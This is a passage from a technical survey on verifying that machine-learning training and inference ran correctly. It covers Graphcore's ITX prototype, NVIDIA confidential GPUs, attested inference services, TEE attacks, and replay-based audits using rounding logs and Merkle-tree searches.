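Suppose the job stops after step 9,000 and the host restarts it from step 3,000. If the checkpoint restores all of s_3000, every later step produces the same state as in the reference run, so the final weights are also the same. The host has delayed the job by making the chip repeat 6,000 steps, but this does not violate integrity.

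This reasoning fails if the checkpoint leaves out any part of s_t, including the offsets. If the program returned to the first image after every restart, it would train on some images more often than on others. ITX restores the offsets from the encrypted checkpoint and gives the host an unencrypted copy, so that the host knows which data to send. The IV check would detect a host that sent data from a different position.

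The state of the random-number generator is another part, and Vaswani and colleagues do not list it among the contents of a checkpoint. A program might use random numbers for stochastic rounding or for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during each training step. If the restarted job draws new random numbers, every later step may differ and the final weights will almost certainly not match. The same could happen if the job moves to another IPU with its own random seed. A program can avoid this by saving the generator's state, or by calculating the random numbers for each step from a fixed seed and the step number.

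Many training methods also keep running values in addition to the weights. With momentum, for example, each change to a weight depends partly on earlier changes. Let w be a weight, g the gradient (the direction and size of change that the current batch calls for) and v the running value. A typical step is:

v ← 0.9v + g, then w ← w − 0.1v

If w = 1, v = 2 and g = 1, the update gives v = 2.8 and w = 0.72. If a restart has reset v to 0, the same update gives v = 1 and w = 0.9. Vaswani and colleagues mention the weights and "metadata, such as" the offsets, so it is unclear whether their checkpoints would include values like v.

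If checkpoints are incomplete, the host could force a restart that might lead to a different outcome. The host cannot read the weights, and the parties must approve every restart. The hospital should still keep its own record of restarts, because the report identifies a restart by the checkpoint from which the job resumes and would show the same numbers for two restarts from the same checkpoint.

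Even an accidental crash would make the weights differ from those of an uninterrupted run. If the hospital wanted bitwise equivalence and could not rely on the checkpoints, it would have to restart the job from the beginning.

### What the experiments measured

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board, using one IPU at a reduced speed of 900 MHz. They trained three sizes of ResNet, a type of network for recognising images, on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small images in ten categories, of which 50,000 are for training.

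| Network | Images per second without ITX | Images per second with ITX | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The percentages fall because most of the extra time is the same regardless of how long a job runs. Training ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 seconds without, a difference of 34 seconds. Judging by the speeds in the table, ResNet-20 also took about 34 seconds longer with ITX, but its training lasted only about a minute without it. According to the researchers, 96% of the extra time was spent setting up, launching and closing down the TEE, and 4% on encryption during training. If that share applies to ResNet-110, encryption added less than two seconds to a run of almost 19 minutes.

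The abstracts of both papers report an overhead of less than 5%, which is true only of the largest network. The researchers expect the fixed overhead to be negligible for modern models that train for days or weeks. That seems plausible for one chip, but large models need many chips, and the experiments did not measure the overhead of protecting the traffic between them.

ITX was also 13 to 17 times faster than training inside an AMD SEV-SNP TEE on 48 processor cores. This is mainly because an accelerator is faster than an ordinary processor. The IPU was already 12 to 20 times faster without any protection on either side. SEV-SNP itself added 8% to 14% overhead.

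None of these measurements tests bitwise equivalence. Both versions of the paper report equal prediction accuracy but no comparison of the weights. Equal accuracy does not establish equivalence, because two models could each get 9,000 of the 10,000 test images right while making mistakes on different ones. The conference page for the 2023 paper by Vaswani and colleagues has the text and a video of the talk, but no code or data that would let others compare the weights.

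The researchers could have trained ResNet-110 with a fixed seed, once with ITX and once without, and then compared two hashes. Based on their timings, the two runs would have taken about 37 minutes in total. Matching hashes would have shown that the protections leave the arithmetic unchanged.

Even matching hashes would not have shown that ITX stops an attacker, because nobody attacked either run. Testing that would require someone to swap frames, tamper with checkpoints and try to write to the chip's memory. The researchers confirmed that the manufactured chip's security hardware worked as specified, but in the 2022 paper they left attempts to defeat it for future work. The case for bitwise equivalence therefore rests on the design, which the prototype only partly implements.

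### Gaps in the prototype

The prototype's most important omission is probably that it does not hash the binary after loading it. The host still cannot alter the binary, because it does not have the developer's key, but the developer could encrypt a different program from the one the hospital reviewed. The manifest would contain the right hash and the attestation report would look correct, but nothing would check that the chip was running the program described in the manifest. The omission matters most when the parties do not trust one another, which is the situation ITX is supposed to handle.

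The prototype also cannot yet resume securely from a checkpoint, so the discussion of old checkpoints applies only to the design. It supports only one of the two IPUs on its board.

The hardware also has gaps. The CCU is a separate chip, connected to the IPU through another microcontroller. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with physical access could tap these connections to steal the keys on their way to the IPU. With the keys, the attacker could read the data and forge frames that pass every check. The links between IPUs are not encrypted, so an attacker could also change the data that chips exchange when training a model together. The threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the server, so the prototype does not stop every attack it is meant to stop. Its users therefore have to trust the connections on the board and the second microcontroller's firmware.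 The researchers say a later IPU could solve both problems by including the CCU's functions on the chip and encrypting the links.

Even with a finished version, customers would have to trust the IPU, the CCU and its firmware, the compiler, the machine-learning framework and Graphcore's system for issuing certificates. They would not have to trust the host with their secrets or the result. The host could still observe the number and size of the batches, the chip's power use and the time each round takes. Vaswani and colleagues think this reveals little about typical training jobs.

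Vaswani and colleagues built and measured ITX only for training, but in their 2023 paper they explain how it could also serve inference requests. If a model has a few regular users, the chip can hold a separate encryption key for each. A service with many changing users would need another server with its own TEE to receive the requests, re-encrypt them in batches and pass them to the IPU. That server would be part of the TCB because it could change a request or an answer. They did not test whether such a service would achieve result equivalence.

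It is unclear whether ITX ever reached customers. It existed as experimental support on a non-production board, and in 2023 the researchers still wrote that turning it into a product would take significant work. IPUs themselves did reach customers. Graphcore (2019) announced a preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and commercial products launched in November 2019, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*.

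Graphcore's TensorFlow software had a feature called "verified transfers", with settings for keys and verification. Graphcore removed it in version 2.3 without explaining what the feature had done. It may have been connected with ITX, but the only evidence for that is the names. There is no known announcement of a product with ITX, so ITX is best treated as a research prototype.

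## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and attested inference services

ITX appears to have remained a prototype, but NVIDIA sells confidential computing as a feature of its data-centre GPUs. It introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The hospital and the developer could rent such a GPU and run their existing program on it without changes, but they would have to trust much more software than ITX requires.

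NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how confidential computing works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the messages between an H100 and its software and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

### How a confidential session works

A confidential GPU cannot work alone. It needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP to run a confidential virtual machine (one inside a TEE), which holds the program, the data, an operating system and NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, a session on an H100 starts roughly as follows:

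1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware before running it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU closes most of its memory and control registers to the host.
4. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
5. If the report is correct, the customer lets the GPU accept work.

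To test the third step, Gu and colleagues tried to read all roughly four million positions in the H100's control space, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why they remain visible.

The report in the fourth step relies on a key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacture. The report contains 64 records of hashes of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the checking software compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The software also checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

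The GPU's report shows that the chip is genuine and correctly configured, but it does not identify the hospital's training program. The processor's report identifies the program because it includes a measurement of what the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch. The hospital therefore needs both reports before it releases the keys to its images.

Once the job is running, the GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the software encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there, checks it and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Results return the same way. As in ITX, each message has a position in a sequence, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host sends again.

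The staging buffer is slow, and programmers must encrypt everything that passes through it. A newer standard would let the GPU read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly over a connection that the hardware encrypts. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for parts of the standard in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

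An H100 keeps data unencrypted in memory that shares a package with the GPU chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of CPU and GPU TEEs, says Blackwell adds encryption for this memory.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Anyone who could alter this traffic during training could alter the final weights. For servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which places all eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. This mode attests the GPUs and the switches but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. ITX's prototype also left traffic between its chips unencrypted.

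According to NVIDIA, Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA announced its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. They did not test whether the protections resist attack. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai.

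| Job | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output per second |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 4 | About 1.5% less |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | About 3% less |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | About 14% less |
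| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 | 24% more time |

In confidential mode, the arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions, because the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits a kernel. One model took 4.51 milliseconds to generate a token for each request in a batch of eight with confidential mode off, and 6.79 milliseconds with it on. Each of these steps involved about 185 submissions, which together added more than 2 milliseconds.

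Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole sequence of kernels and submitting it once. In a synthetic test, this cut the running time in confidential mode from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the CPU. The adapted software moves that transfer to a separate thread so the GPU can keep working.

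With several GPUs, the main source of slowdown is encrypting NVLink traffic, which reduced the link's bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. A job spread over several servers would probably slow down even more, since confidential mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU and the network. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this or the time needed for startup and attestation.

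NVIDIA claims that inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed, which agrees with the best of these results. On the older H100, moving data between the processor and GPU was an important source of overhead, according to earlier work summarised in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

These figures don't measure whether a protected run produces the same bits as an unprotected one, and it might not. Some software times several kernels and picks the fastest, but confidential mode disables the GPU's usual timers because they could leak information. Asad and Grunseid warn that the software then chooses from unusable measurements. Confidential mode also blocks a feature that some kernels use to combine results from several GPUs, so the software falls back on another method. Either change could alter the reduction order. To compare a confidential run with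 a reference run, the hospital should probably do both with confidential mode on, or fix the choice of kernels in advance.

### The software that directs the GPU

An IPU's binary contains its whole schedule, but software on the CPU chooses which kernel a GPU runs next, so protecting the data is not enough to guarantee integrity on a GPU. Vaswani and colleagues argue that the software in control, the driver and the runtime (the library that programs use to launch work), "must be trusted to guarantee integrity".

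GuardNN has this weakness. A host that controls the schedule could skip the weight update in every other training step, and every image would still pass its integrity check. The operator would learn nothing, but the hospital would get a model with half the training it ordered.

NVIDIA moves the software that issues the instructions into the confidential virtual machine and protects the commands on their way to the GPU, so the host can't choose the kernels. But the TCB then includes the guest operating system, the driver and the runtime, as well as the processor's TEE, the GPU and its firmware. Gu and colleagues note that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's integrity too.

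Parts of this software are also closed source. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but not that of the runtime and separate driver for CUDA, its GPU programming platform. The hospital can compare hashes to check that it has NVIDIA's versions of these, but it cannot review what they do.

Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 protected the contents of commands and most bulk transfers, but left some of the information that coordinates them exposed in shared memory. A hostile host might use this to reorder, repeat or omit certain management commands, which the researchers describe as a partial loss of integrity. This is a milder form of the problem Vaswani and colleagues warned about.

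It is unclear whether such interference could change a model's weights. The commands that launch the customer's kernels pass through the closed CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how that software protects the commands. They tested driver versions 550 and 570 and reported their findings to NVIDIA, so newer versions may behave differently.

### What attested services promise

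Most people use large models through a service rather than by renting a GPU. That service may run on confidential hardware and offer attestation to its users. Such services mostly promise privacy, but Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that privacy depends on the integrity of the code, because an altered program could send the user's prompts elsewhere.

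*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to design such a service. In its reference design, the model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key management system. A program in a TEE sends its attestation report to this system, which releases the key only if the measurement in the report matches an approved program. Users can also check the report before they encrypt their prompts for the TEE.

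Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties be able to audit the source code, build the program themselves and get an identical file. Vaswani and colleagues suggest the same precautions for a training script.

The design guarantees that an approved program handled the request, but not that the answer equals a reference. Even the guarantee about the program is optional for users, and without it they have to trust the model's owner. The program is a general loader that can run many models, so a user cannot tell from its measurement alone which weights it loaded. The key management system gives the owner some control over which weights are loaded, but a user would need further evidence to identify them.

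Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Gloria Z describes a pattern it shares with services from Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, in which the user's device checks the server's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the TEE, and the company publishes logs of its software or lets outsiders audit it. Apple's devices send requests only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple promises that the published software ran and that nobody, including Apple, could see the request. It has not promised that an answer will match one from a reference run.

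Tinfoil, a company that runs open models on confidential hardware, also attests the weights. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains that without this, a customer cannot tell whether a provider has replaced a model with a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Ordinary attestation would not detect the change because the server loads the weights from disk after the hardware takes its measurement.

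Tinfoil measures both a hash of the weights and the code that will check them. Before the service starts, a program splits the weights file into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of these hashes, repeating until one 32-byte root hash remains. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, and changing one bit in any of them changes the root hash.

The operating system receives the root hash as a startup setting, so the hardware includes it in the measurement. Whenever the inference software reads a block from disk, the operating system hashes the block and checks that it leads to the same root hash. If it doesn't, the read fails. The inference software needs no changes.

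Anyone can download a public model, calculate its root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation report. If the model is secret, customers can still check that the hash stays the same over time, which shows that they are getting the same weights. A hospital that had trained its own model could compare hashes to show that the service runs exactly that model.

The hashes make the files about 0.8% larger. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer, but answering requests took no extra time because the checks stop once the weights are in GPU memory. From then on, the guarantee depends on the GPU keeping them intact.

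Tinfoil's promise is stronger than the others because it covers both the code and the weights. But it applies only to what the service runs, not to its outputs. Two customers could send the same prompt to the same attested model and get different answers without Tinfoil breaking its promise.

### From the right code to the right result

Result equivalence requires more than these services promise. Let P be the program, w the weights and x the request. Let e stand for everything else that can affect the answer, such as the sampling seed, the choice of kernels and the other requests in the batch. The answer is then some function of all four:

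y = f(P, w, x, e)

Attestation identifies P, and a method like Tinfoil's identifies w. An authenticated channel protects x and carries y back to the user. If all of these match the reference run, the answer will also match, provided that e is the same or makes no difference. The argument from the right code to the right result therefore needs three premises:

- The hardware is correct: it isolates the program and carries out its instructions as specified.
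- The attestation keys are sound: only genuine hardware in the reported state can sign a valid report.
- What was measured fixes the execution: given the request, nothing outside the measurement can change the answer.

A service could satisfy the first two premises but not the last. For example, the attestation report does not record which other requests were in the batch, even though they can change the rounding.

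If a program has a bug in how it handles memory, an attacker may also be able to change its behaviour after launch with a malicious input. The attestation report will still look correct because it describes the program as it started. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, proposes to close this gap by recording what enters the program while it runs.

Their system keeps a running hash of every input, in order. A customer who knows what the inputs should have been can calculate the expected hash and compare it with the system's. The hospital could use this to check that the host had delivered the right images in the right order.

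Huang and colleagues built versions for AMD SEV-SNP and for Penglai, a research TEE. Training a small language model with 124 million parameters took 0.47% longer. For two small image networks, training took 0.4% to 5.9% longer and inference 0.5% to 18.3% longer, depending on the batch size.

This method would suit the hospital's training job better than a public inference service, because the customer has to know every input and users of a shared service cannot see each other's prompts. Like Subramanyan and colleagues' formal model, it also assumes that the inputs determine the execution, so it does not suit a GPU program with atomic additions.

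### Attacks on the hardware and its keys

Published attacks have cast doubt on the other two premises. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, half of them from 2025 and 2026. These flaws matter for GPUs too, because the confidential virtual machine controls the GPU. One of the attacks, BadRAM, requires access to a server's memory modules, and AMD has responded to it with new firmware.

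Other attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could extract secret keys from TEEs on current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases, these included the keys that sign attestation reports, even on fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a TEE that does not exist. The researchers also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, since a customer relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is attached to a real confidential virtual machine.

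The hospital would check the signature, the measurement and its own challenge in the forged report, find them all correct, and send its decryption keys to the attacker. Tinfoil's root hash would not prevent this, because a forged report can contain any hash.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside what their products aim to prevent, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. The Confidential Computing Consortium takes a broader position, which covers simple physical attacks. The vendors' position also shifts responsibility to whoever guards the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic already require the service provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, but that guarantee gives little assurance if the provider is the suspected attacker. Attestation remains useful against someone who takes over the host's software remotely, because TEE.fail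 does not give such an attacker the same power.

Assuming that hardware is correct also means assuming that its memory keeps its contents. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack in which one program flips bits in another program's GPU memory. They demonstrated it on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU, where flipping a single bit reduced an image model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and available memory.

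GPUHammer did not break a confidential GPU. The attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU, but a confidential GPU normally serves one customer's virtual machine at a time. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 also use a different type of memory and normally run with error correction on. But if a weight did change after loading, neither the attestation report nor Tinfoil's disk checks would show it. To detect the change, the hospital would have to hash the weights again in GPU memory or compare the service's answers with ones it had computed elsewhere.

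## Auditing a training run by repeating it

A customer who does not want to depend on a chip maker's attestation keys can ask someone else to repeat the training. Suppose a cloud company trains the hospital's model on unprotected GPUs, and the hospital later suspects the company skipped some of the work. An auditor can rerun the job on its own GPUs and compare the two sets of weights. If every bit matches and the auditor is honest, the hospital has direct evidence of bitwise equivalence, which neither ITX nor a confidential GPU provides.

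The auditor's GPU may round differently from the company's, so repeating the run may produce different weights even if the company did everything right. The earliest scheme accepted weights that were close enough. Most later ones try to make the two machines produce identical results.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model keep a record that a verifier can check. The record was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let a model's owner check the work of untrusted computers that helped train it.

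The trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier then calculates how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the training data). It loads the checkpoint before each of these moves, repeats the k steps with the recorded batches, and accepts the result if

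distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's weights, W is the trainer's recorded weights and δ is a threshold. This is a tolerance test, which accepts a result close enough to the recomputed one instead of requiring equality. The verifier checks the largest moves because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, so a forged record is more likely to contain a suspicious jump.

The threshold is necessary because of noise from the hardware and its software libraries. Jia and colleagues describe a training step as

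W_(t+1) = W_t − ηg_t + z_t

where η is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient and z_t is the noise. The differences build up from one step to the next.

To measure how much a repeated training run differs from the original, researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and then repeated the training with the same initial weights and batches. They expressed the difference as a share of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run of 200 epochs, it was about 96%, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

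Turning on the software's deterministic operations reduced the 96% to about 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with a larger network, ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues therefore compared only short stretches of training and set δ above the largest honest error but well below the distance between unrelated models.

A trainer can pass this test with weights that differ from the verifier's by no more than δ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that Thudi and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) later found that trainers could forge such records.

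### Recording which way each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues tried to eliminate the noise so that an auditor could insist on identical weights. With a fixed seed and deterministic settings, they could already get identical weights by repeating a run on the same type of GPU. Runs on different types of GPU could still differ because the GPUs use different reduction orders.

Suppose the hospital wants its weights in FP32. The trainer computes each layer in the more precise 64-bit format, FP64, and then rounds the layer's output to FP32, both when the network makes its predictions and when it calculates the gradients. A different reduction order usually changes only the last few digits of an FP64 number, and rounding to FP32 usually removes the difference.

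Rounding fails when the two machines' values are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both machines round to one decimal place, and the trainer calculates 0.2499 while the auditor calculates 0.2501. These values are almost equal, but the trainer rounds to 0.2 and the auditor to 0.3, so all later calculations start from different numbers.

To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded, in this example "down". The auditor would have rounded 0.2501 up, but it follows the log and uses 0.2, so both machines have the same value again.

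The auditor cannot follow the trainer's direction every time, however. If the trainer has 0.3001 and the auditor has 0.2999, both round to 0.3, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 0.2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its value is further than a threshold, τ, from the rounded result. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the auditor rounds as usual. With τ = 0.04, the log works as follows:

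| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Trainer's distance from its rounded result | Log entry | Both use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2499 | 0.2501 | 0.0499 | Down | 0.2 |
| 0.3001 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | Ignore | 0.3 |
| 0.2300 | 0.2301 | 0.0300 | Ignore | 0.2 |

Unlike δ, τ does not allow the final weights to differ. It only determines which rounding directions the auditor copies.

A higher τ makes the log smaller, because it produces more "ignore" entries and long runs of the same entry compress well. But if τ is too high, the trainer will log "ignore" when the auditor needed the direction. The best τ depends on the operation. A convolution, which image networks use to detect patterns, adds up many products, so its results differ more between GPUs than those of a normalisation layer, which rescales numbers.

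Srivastava and colleagues therefore choose τ separately for each kind of layer. They run the layer on random inputs on two types of GPU and collect the cases in which the GPUs round differently. They then search for the highest τ at which a direction would still have been logged in every case.

If the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers counts as 1, a rounding boundary is 0.5 from the nearest number. On this scale, the thresholds were 0.305 for a convolution, 0.465 for an ordinary linear layer and 0.499 for normalisation. If values were spread evenly across the gap, the trainer would log a direction for about 39% of the convolution's outputs but only 0.2% of the normalisation layer's.

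These thresholds come from tests on random inputs, so they do not guarantee agreement. If two GPUs differed even once by more than they had in the tests, an honest trainer could fail the audit. The scheme would then lack completeness, although it would not have accepted a wrong model.

### Who controls the log

Under the "fixed choices" version of bitwise equivalence, r includes the rounding log as well as the seed and the data order. But the trainer writes the log and so has some control over r.

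Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. If the two machines' values straddle a rounding boundary n times, the trainer could choose either rounding direction each time, and so select from up to 2ⁿ models that would all pass the audit. The researchers argue that this does not let the trainer plant a backdoor of its choice, because it still has to use the agreed data and settings.

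They also found that the weights differed by an average distance of 1.1 when only the GPU type changed and 133.2 when only the data order changed. A customer who would accept any random data order is therefore unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its rounding. They leave a full analysis of dishonest logs to future work.

The paper's argument assumes that the auditor copies a direction only when its own value is close to a boundary, but the paper's correction rule does not check this. In the one-decimal example, a dishonest trainer could log "down" for 0.28, and the auditor would change its 0.3 to 0.2. The auditor could prevent this by rejecting any entry that would change a value that is not close to a boundary. Many corrections should also raise suspicion, because honest runs need very few.

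### Finding the first step that differs

If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, either may be at fault. Srivastava and colleagues want a judge to settle the dispute without repeating the whole run. Their method builds on a "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains.

Both parties hash the weights at regular checkpoints and build a Merkle tree, which combines these hashes in pairs, level by level, into one root hash, much as Tinfoil does with the blocks of a weights file. If the two roots match, all the checkpoints match and the trainer passes.

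If the roots differ, the parties search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the trainer skipped an update between the fifth and the sixth. The first five hashes match and the last three do not, because each later step starts from the altered weights. The search takes three comparisons:

1. The hashes covering checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference is among 5 to 8.
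2. The hashes covering 5 and 6 differ, so the first difference is one of these two.
3. The hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so the first difference is at 6.

The judge now has to repeat only the steps between checkpoints 5 and 6, starting from weights that both parties accept.

This binary search halves the number of candidates with each comparison, so it stays short even for a long run. In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a network for about 78,000 steps. With a checkpoint every five steps, there would be roughly 15,600 checkpoints, but the search would need only 14 comparisons. The tree is also small, because each hash takes 32 bytes however large the model is.

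A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and the judge can penalise an auditor for a false alarm. The customer may hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to detect any attack that changes the weights at a checkpoint.

The scheme is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless it suspects a problem. This method detects interference only after someone has paid for an audit, whereas ITX tries to prevent the host from interfering. The binary search leaves the judge little to compute, but the auditor still has to repeat the entire training run.

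### Tests on three types of GPU

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on NVIDIA's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, by training it further on text by Shakespeare.

The final FP32 weights were identical for every pairing of trainer and auditor GPUs. When the auditor did not copy the trainer's rounding directions, the weights diverged, even though both machines still computed in FP64 and rounded to FP32. The identical weights are much stronger evidence of bitwise equivalence than the equal accuracy that Vaswani and colleagues reported for ITX, but the experiment did not include an attacker.

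The researchers also had to make the random numbers match across GPUs. With the same seed, PyTorch, the software library they used, gave the same random numbers on different GPUs only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. For longer lists, one of the GPU types they checked produced different numbers, so they generated those lists in pieces.

The costs for each training step were as follows:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
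|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | About 25 | About 21 |

Training therefore took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. These ratios may understate the slowdown, because the researchers list the slowness of higher-precision training as a limitation but do not say whether the baseline already used FP64.

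Most of the reduction in the log's size comes from packing five entries into each byte. An entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 possible combinations, which fit into a byte's 256 values. Compression saves about another tenth, with help from the adaptive threshold.

The log is still large. At 96 MB per step, the full ResNet-50 run of 100 epochs would produce about 7.5 TB. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for one epoch would produce about 43 GB, less than one hundredth of the space the trainer would need to store the weights at every step for proof-of-learning.

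For ResNet-50, the auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million log entries in each step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely, by setting the last six bits of each FP32 number to zero, removed the need for corrections in the steps tested and did not change accuracy, but it slowed training. Coarser rounding does not rule out a disagreement between the trainer and the auditor, and one missed correction in a long run would make the hashes differ.

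The method is much faster than cryptographic proofs of correct training. For a single training step on 16 images with the VGG-11 network, a zero-knowledge proof system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 22 minutes, while training and auditing took Srivastava and colleagues about 6 seconds. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, a proof system by Garg and colleagues took 72 seconds and produced 350 MB of data, compared with 7 seconds and 106 KB for the auditing method. But proof systems do not need a trusted auditor, and a zero-knowledge proof keeps the data secret.

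Srivastava and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a start-up that wants to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times the size of the largest model they tested. A model that large needs many GPUs, but they leave training on more than one GPU to future work.

### Extending the method to larger models

Training on a cluster of GPUs introduces another source of rounding differences. Each GPU calculates a gradient from its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add these gradients together. The auditor has to add them in the same order to reproduce the rounding.

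Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that they trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100s in a way that anyone can audit. They work for Gensyn, which is building a network of untrusted GPUs for machine learning. They used RepOps rather than a rounding log. RepOps, introduced in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), is a library that performs each operation in the same order on every device. They also fixed the order of the data and the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients.

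An auditor can therefore repeat any step of the run on one device. The device does each GPU's share of the work in turn and adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. Gensyn published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team compared hashes for the steps that the run repeated after a restart.

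Judging by the reported speeds, repeating a typical step on a single H100 would take about 15 minutes, and repeating the whole run would take about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. If the initial state is correct and every step passes, the final weights must be correct.

The drawback is slower training. They report that their software was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch on the full cluster, excluding hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. With hashing included, as in the published run, their figures imply it was closer to seven times slower.

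With *Hawkeye* (2026), by Badash, Boneh and colleagues, the trainer uses its GPU as usual, and the auditor imitates that GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, say that Hawkeye exactly reproduces matrix multiplications on NVIDIA GPUs. This is only part of what auditing a full training run requires, but if the method were extended to every operation in training, the trainer would not need a log and the auditor would not need the same GPU.

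### Checking only some of the steps

Repeating a whole run may cost as much as the customer paid for it, so some schemes check only a sample. In ReplayAudit, the trainer saves checkpoints and hashes its records as it goes, so it cannot change the records afterwards without changing the hashes. The auditor chooses steps at random only after training, then repeats each one from the checkpoint before it.

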